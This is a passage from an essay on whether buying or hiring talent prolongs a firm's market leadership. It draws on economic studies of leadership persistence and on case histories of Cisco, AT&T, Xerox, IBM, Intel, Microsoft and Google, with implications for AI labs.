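| 3.75% | 27 years | 68% | 47% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 40 years | 78% | 60% | 36% |

Suppose hiring cut a leader's yearly risk of losing its lead from 5% to 3.75%. If the firm earned $50 billion a year while it led and nothing afterwards, the cut would be worth more than $40 billion, with future profits discounted at 8% a year. That is more than any of the recent talent deals cost. A leader might pay a great deal for a small reduction in risk, if hiring does reduce it.

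The formula assumes that a firm's risk of losing its lead stays the same however long it has led. Van Esbroeck (2025) found in *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* that this is roughly true of the largest companies. Their chance of staying at the top hardly depended on their rank, and those that had been there longer were only slightly more likely to stay.

### How long leaders keep their place

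Market leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept first place for an average of 20 years from 1975, according to *The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009). That corresponds to about a 5% chance of losing first place each year. Leads tended to be shorter in industries that spent heavily on research and longer in those that needed a lot of capital, and AI needs a great deal of both.

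Even a 20-year lead doesn't prove that the leader is better, because a lead can last that long by chance. If two players toss a fair coin 20 times, with one scoring a point for heads and the other for tails, there is about a 35% chance that the lead never passes from one to the other. Sutton (2007) therefore asked whether leaders last longer than they would by chance, in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*.

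Sutton studied 45 Japanese industries, including beer, photographic film and cash registers. In his benchmark, the gap between the two largest firms is as likely to widen as to narrow each year, whatever its size. The variance of changes in a firm's market share is proportional to that share, so a firm with 40% of the market has swings about twice as large as one with 10%. Sutton (2004), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries, compared with 14.7 expected by chance. The difference could be due to chance, since 11 is within the 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9.

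A second test covered 18 industries in which the two firms had already drawn level. If the firms were equally capable, their positions should have crossed again in about nine of these industries during the later half of the remaining years. This happened in five, a result that would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The published paper concludes that leaders last longer than chance predicts in at least some industries.

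Sutton chose Japan partly because mergers there were rare. Only one merger in 25 years involved leading firms in these industries, and no new entrant overtook a leader. Leaders can therefore last for decades without buying their main competitors, although Sutton did not measure how many small companies they bought or whom they hired.

Large American companies have also lasted fairly well, although remaining large is easier than remaining the leader. In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) found that 21% of the 500 largest industrial companies of 1955 were still on *Fortune*'s list of the 1,000 largest companies in 2018. Another 21% survived only as part of a company that had acquired them, sometimes after they ran into trouble.

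The old companies that lead today have not always done so. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 dated from between 1880 and 1920, but only 50 of those had been among the 388 largest in 1955. Ma and colleagues attribute this generation's success to a new technology that favoured large-scale production and to experience that gave early adopters a lasting advantage. They found no such generation among retailers and wholesalers, where learning seems to have protected early firms less. If AI resembles manufacturing, early experience could protect today's leaders for a long time, provided they keep that knowledge when people leave.

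### Has it become harder to displace a leader?

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found in *Declining Industrial Dynamism* that the risk of a leading US firm losing its position rose from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. They measured how often one of the four largest firms in an industry dropped out of the top four within four years. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, quotes Bessen as saying that this risk fell from over 20% to around 10%. At those rates, a firm's chance of staying in the top four for 20 years rises from about 33% to 59%.

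In banking, the risk of displacement fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s, according to Bessen (2023). He says there are still plenty of financial startups with new ideas, but that they have not displaced the large banks, partly because the banks make it hard for customers to switch.

The same researchers tested whether acquisitions explain the decline in displacement by comparing the largest firms with the next largest (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021, *Declining Industrial Disruption*). The gaps in mergers, research spending and lobbying did not change in step with the decline. The gap in spending on proprietary software widened greatly, and they conclude that this spending caused most of the decline. Walmart and Amazon, for example, wrote software to manage their stock and deliver faster, and smaller competitors could not easily copy it.

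This is evidence against acquisitions as the main reason leaders became safer in the economy as a whole. Hiring could still have helped them, because firms need good programmers to write their own software and the study did not track where those programmers came from. EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) gives another explanation, that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to followers. Hiring could contribute to that slowdown if experts who might have taught a follower's staff work for the leader instead.

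Other studies of displacement disagree about the trend. Van Esbroeck found that turnover among the largest American firms has increased since 1950, while a company's chance of staying at the top of the Brussels stock exchange has been fairly stable for almost two centuries. He ranked companies across the whole economy, so a firm could drop down his list because its industry shrank, even if it still led that industry. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, a 2025 OECD study of 15 European countries, found that leaders were about as easy to challenge in 2019 as in 2000, with some signs that challenging them had become harder.

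### How much growth comes from firms that already lead?

A leader that can keep improving its existing products doesn't need a revolutionary invention every few years. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) estimated how much American productivity growth came from such improvements. They inferred this from changes in the number of people each company employed, because they had no data on the products themselves.

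In their model, a firm that takes over a competitor's product gains many jobs at once, and the competitor loses many. A firm that improves its own product grows only slightly. If most innovation came from creative destruction, employment at most companies would change by large amounts. Too many of the actual changes were small for that to be the case.

| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
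|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Incumbents replacing other firms' products | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Entrants replacing other firms' products | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Entrants creating new kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

An incumbent here is any firm at least five years old, so most incumbents are not dominant. The estimates also depend on the model, which doesn't fit the data perfectly. Even for 2003–2013, it predicts fewer small increases in employment than the data contain.

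The table doesn't show whether the improvements came from long-standing staff, new recruits or the engineers of a startup the firm had bought. But the result makes buying look more promising as a long-term strategy, because a leader can buy a good product once and then grow for years by improving it, provided it has people who can do that work.

Large firms also produce some of the more original inventions. Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* that the very largest firms' share of patents combining technologies in new ways fell until about 2000 and has since risen sharply. A firm can combine existing technologies in a new way without doing basic research, so this share could rise even as corporate science declined.

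A firm that stops inventing is more vulnerable to other firms' inventions. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou, 2025) compared descriptions of companies' technology with other firms' recent innovations. When other major innovators developed technology similar to a company's own, the company's profits tended to grow more slowly over the next seven years, especially if it wasn't innovating itself.

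### Why hard disk makers were late

Economists can study many technology leaders in the hard disk industry because its main product changed several times within two decades, as disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Igami (2013), an early draft of a study of the industry, reports that only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind new firms.

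Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, considers three possible influences on established hard drive makers' decisions to adopt a new drive. The new drive would take sales from their old ones, which is Arrow's replacement effect. Adopting it might cost them more or less than it cost an entrant. They also had a reason to adopt it early, to discourage others from entering.

He focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers would replace one size with the other, and how each maker's profits varied with the number of competitors. He then inferred the cost of adopting the new size from when firms adopted it. For example, if adoption looked very profitable but few firms went ahead, the cost must have been high. Finally, he simulated what established makers would have done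 if they had ignored the new drives' effect on their old products.

The loss of sales of old drives explained at least 57% of the gap between established makers and entrants in adopting the new ones. Established makers delayed even though they had strong reasons to move early and could adopt the new drives at substantially lower cost than entrants. The estimate assumes, among other simplifications, that firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs, and it covers only one technological change in one industry.

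If the result applies more widely, hiring better engineers would do little for a leader that is slow because it has an older product to protect. The disk makers could already innovate more cheaply than entrants, so lack of ability was not their main problem. To move faster, managers would also have had to accept lower sales of the old drives or let a separate team compete with the rest of the company.

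### Cisco: the best case for buying

By the early 1990s, Cisco led the market for routers, which direct data between computer networks. Large customers then became interested in switches, a faster way to connect computers within a building. In 1993 Cisco bought Crescendo Communications, a small switch maker, for about $95 million. Switches became its largest business, and by the end of 2000 Cisco had bought about 70 more companies.

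Three Crescendo engineers, Mario Mazzola, Prem Jain and Luca Cafiero, later led a series of startups that Cisco funded and then bought. They left for good in 2016, 23 years after the original deal. This arrangement let them start companies while Cisco kept what they invented, although Cisco had to pay for their work again each time.

Other people who joined Cisco through acquisitions later competed with it. Andy Bechtolsheim joined when Cisco bought his startup Granite Systems in 1996, and later co-founded Arista Networks. Jayshree Ullal, who had come to Cisco with Crescendo, became Arista's chief executive in 2008. Arista later overtook Cisco in the fastest data-centre switches, the kind of business a leader would have hoped to secure by acquiring the two of them.

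Cisco bought companies but also did its own research, spending about 14% of its sales on research and development in 2000. It had a large sales force and many customers whose staff knew its software, so a startup's switch was worth more to Cisco than to the startup. Its high share price also made the purchases cheap, because it paid for many of them with its own shares. When the share price collapsed after 2000, Cisco bought fewer companies for a time but kept its lead in business networks. This suggests that its customers and distribution protected its lead at least as much as the teams it bought.

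Buying companies worked less well for Cisco outside networking. It paid $590 million for the maker of the Flip video camera in 2009 and closed the business two years later, when phones could record video too.

### AT&T and Xerox: invention without the profits

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, owned Bell Labs, perhaps the most productive corporate laboratory in history. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947 and later the Unix operating system. AT&T had also built its network on inventions it bought. In 1913 it bought rights to Lee de Forest's audion, an early vacuum tube, and its own scientists turned the unreliable device into an amplifier for the first telephone line across the United States. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs to do its own research to use other people's ideas.

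AT&T stayed dominant mainly through its control of the telephone network, which regulators accepted for decades. A 1956 consent decree, which settled an antitrust suit, limited what AT&T could gain from its inventions. It largely confined the company to telephone services and required it to license its existing patents free of charge.

Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer compared later citations of the 7,820 patents that the decree opened up with citations of similar patents that it did not affect. Over the first five years, inventions by other companies that built on the Bell patents increased by 17%, mainly because of small and young companies.

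There was no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T's operating companies bought most of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer. Competitors could use the patents but had few potential customers. Control of the market protected AT&T even after its technology became free to all.

That protection ended in 1984, when another antitrust settlement broke up the company. Bell Labs had developed the idea of a cellular network, but the regional companies took the mobile business in the break-up. In 1994 AT&T paid more than $11 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back into the mobile business. It also bought the computer maker NCR and spun it off within a few years. In 2005 one of the former regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

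In the 1940s, the small company that became Xerox acquired the rights to a copying process that an outsider, Chester Carlson, had invented in 1938. Patents then helped it dominate copying until a 1975 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to license them. Japanese manufacturers soon took much of the market with smaller, cheaper machines.

By then Xerox had opened PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, and it hired much of the centre's team from elsewhere. When the startup Berkeley Computer Corporation failed around 1970, PARC recruited several of its best engineers as a group. They helped build the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen, by 1973. Other PARC researchers developed the laser printer and Ethernet, a standard way to connect computers.

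Hiring this team gave Xerox more important inventions than most firms ever get. Xerox earned a great deal from laser printers, which its existing customers wanted and its sales force knew how to sell. It earned little from the Alto because it had no similar business in personal computers, and other companies took the ideas further. Robert Metcalfe left to found 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and Charles Simonyi took his experience with PARC's word processor to Microsoft. A leader that hires brilliant people may therefore gain little if it has no good way to sell what they invent.

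### IBM, Intel and Microsoft: mixing the two

IBM led the computer industry for decades after it introduced its System/360 family in 1964. It developed the machines itself, and customers stayed partly because their own software ran only on IBM's computers. To enter the personal computer market quickly, IBM bought the main parts from other companies, and the IBM PC appeared in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system.

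This got IBM into the market in about a year. But Microsoft kept the right to license the operating system to other companies, and Compaq and others were soon selling compatible computers. Non-exclusive licences are also common in recent AI deals. A firm that gets a technology this way can catch up quickly, but it needs some other advantage to stay ahead.

IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 and then recovered by selling services and software. It kept a large laboratory throughout and also bought companies, including Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019. The laboratory and the acquisitions helped IBM survive as a large business but did not restore its old position in computing.

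Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel, a competitor, in 1968. Intel's lead later came from its own chip designs and factories, and from the large amount of software written for its processors after IBM chose them. When phones and then AI became important, Intel tried to enter those markets through acquisitions. In AI, it bought two startups that designed chips, Nervana in 2016 and Habana Labs in 2019, and dropped Nervana's main chips soon after buying Habana. Neither team produced a serious competitor to Nvidia's chips, which were supported by years of software development.

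Intel's older business was also in trouble, because the company fell years behind schedule with a new manufacturing process. Intel hired the well-known chip designer Jim Keller in 2018, but he left two years later, and a new chip takes several years to develop. Better designs also could not fully make up for the manufacturing delays.

Microsoft is the strongest example of a company that prolonged its lead by hiring talent. Its older operating system, bought from a small Seattle company in 1981, would have been a poor basis for modern computers. In 1988 Microsoft recruited Dave Cutler from Digital Equipment Corporation, and several of his colleagues followed. They built Windows NT, released in 1993, and current versions of Windows still use its core. Cutler stayed for decades and also worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

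Microsoft's lead depended on a network effect as well as good engineering. A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it. Most programs ran on Windows, so customers wanted Windows, and developers wrote more programs for it. Cutler's team gave Microsoft a better product to offer customers who already had good reasons to stay. Without a network effect, acquisitions could fail. Microsoft paid over $7 billion for Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off more than that the following year, because developers and customers preferred Apple's and Google's systems.

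In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned an order to break up the company. The case may have made Microsoft more cautious towards young internet companies such as Google, although nobody can know what it would have done without the case.

### Google's purchases before the AI boom

Google became the leading search engine through its founders' research at Stanford and the systems its engineers built. Three acquisitions then helped it to extend that lead:

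- Android, which Google bought in 2005, gave it an operating system for phones just before people began to search on them. The founder, Andy Rubin, led the project until 2013, but Google's own engineers did most of the work after the purchase, and phone makers distributed the result.
- YouTube had about 65 employees when Google bought it for $1.65 billion in 2006. Google already had a video service of its own, so it was paying mainly for viewers and the people who uploaded videos. The founders left, and YouTube kept growing.
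- DoubleClick, which cost $3.1 billion, supplied the software that many websites used to sell advertising space. It came with customers on both sides of that market, who would have found it hard to move elsewhere.

Google gained skilled people when it bought YouTube, DoubleClick and Android. But YouTube and DoubleClick also had network effects from the start, and Android soon developed them, so Google could keep much of what it had bought when employees left. Hiring a team to improve an AI model doesn't give Google that protection unless the team's work becomes part of a product that customers are reluctant to leave.

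Google also paid to keep its lead, spending more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through exclusive contracts. In 2025 another court found that it had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market, including the kind of software it had bought with DoubleClick. Product acquisitions worked well for Google in combination with research and distribution, but its long lead does not show how well they would have worked without the conduct the courts found illegal.

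### Why survivors mislead

Like the AI firms compared earlier, most of these seven are survivors. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) reports that IBM's disk-drive business was the only one among the industry's early makers to survive until 1995, and that 109 of the 129 later entrants had also failed by then. Anyone who studied only the survivors might attribute their survival to a strategy that many of the failed firms had also followed.

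Studying only current leaders can make buying talent look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 technology firms buy talent and 100 don't, and after 20 years 50 of the buyers and 10 of the others are leaders. Five out of six leaders have bought talent, but only 5% of the buyers became leaders, compared with 10% of the others. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to start with all the firms that led at some earlier date, including those that later shrank, closed or sold themselves.

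Histories also make good decisions look more obvious than they were. Google's purchase of YouTube seemed expensive at the time, and Cisco's purchase of the Flip camera might look clever today if phones had improved more slowly.

### Why no study has isolated the effect of buying talent

When a firm buys companies because it is behind, as Intel did with its AI startups, buying looks less useful than it is. Buying can look more useful than it is when the firm was already successful. Cisco, for example, could afford so many companies because investors already valued it highly.

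There are also too few technology leaders to test whether buying talent prolongs a lead, even in an ideal experiment. If buying talent cut the yearly risk of displacement from 5% to 3.75%, researchers would have to follow about 330 leaders that bought talent and 330 that didn't for 20 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Studies with larger samples don't measure whether acquisitions prolong a company's lead. *M&As, Innovation and Superstar Firms* (2025) followed 8,314 listed companies from 2008 to 2020. After buying a firm with patents, companies increased their markups, the gap between price and cost, by an average of 2%. A higher markup can mean a better product or weaker competition, and neither guarantees a longer lead. The study of defensive hiring related companies' lifespans to their research spending, not to their acquisitions.

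The OECD paper *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* found that acquired brands went on to perform worse than brands that did not change hands. But a buyer might accept the worse performance if the purchase protected its other brands, and a study of the acquired brand alone would miss that protection.

Researchers also have to decide when a lead has ended. In *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013) examined leading brands over periods of 5 to 89 years and asked whether those that lost first place could regain it. *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, in strategy+business, reports that these brands had little time to do so. Model rankings are a poor measure of this kind of leadership because an AI laboratory can take first place on a benchmark and lose it within weeks, as Google did in 2026.

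A better comparison might be between leaders that completed a purchase and leaders that narrowly missed one, because they lost a close bidding contest or the deal collapsed for an unrelated reason. Bernstein made a similar comparison with stock-market listings. Economists would need cases from many industries and would have to account for each firm's later purchases, since a leader that loses one team can usually hire another. In AI, the first large license-and-hire deals date from 2024, so a twenty-year record will not exist until the 2040s.
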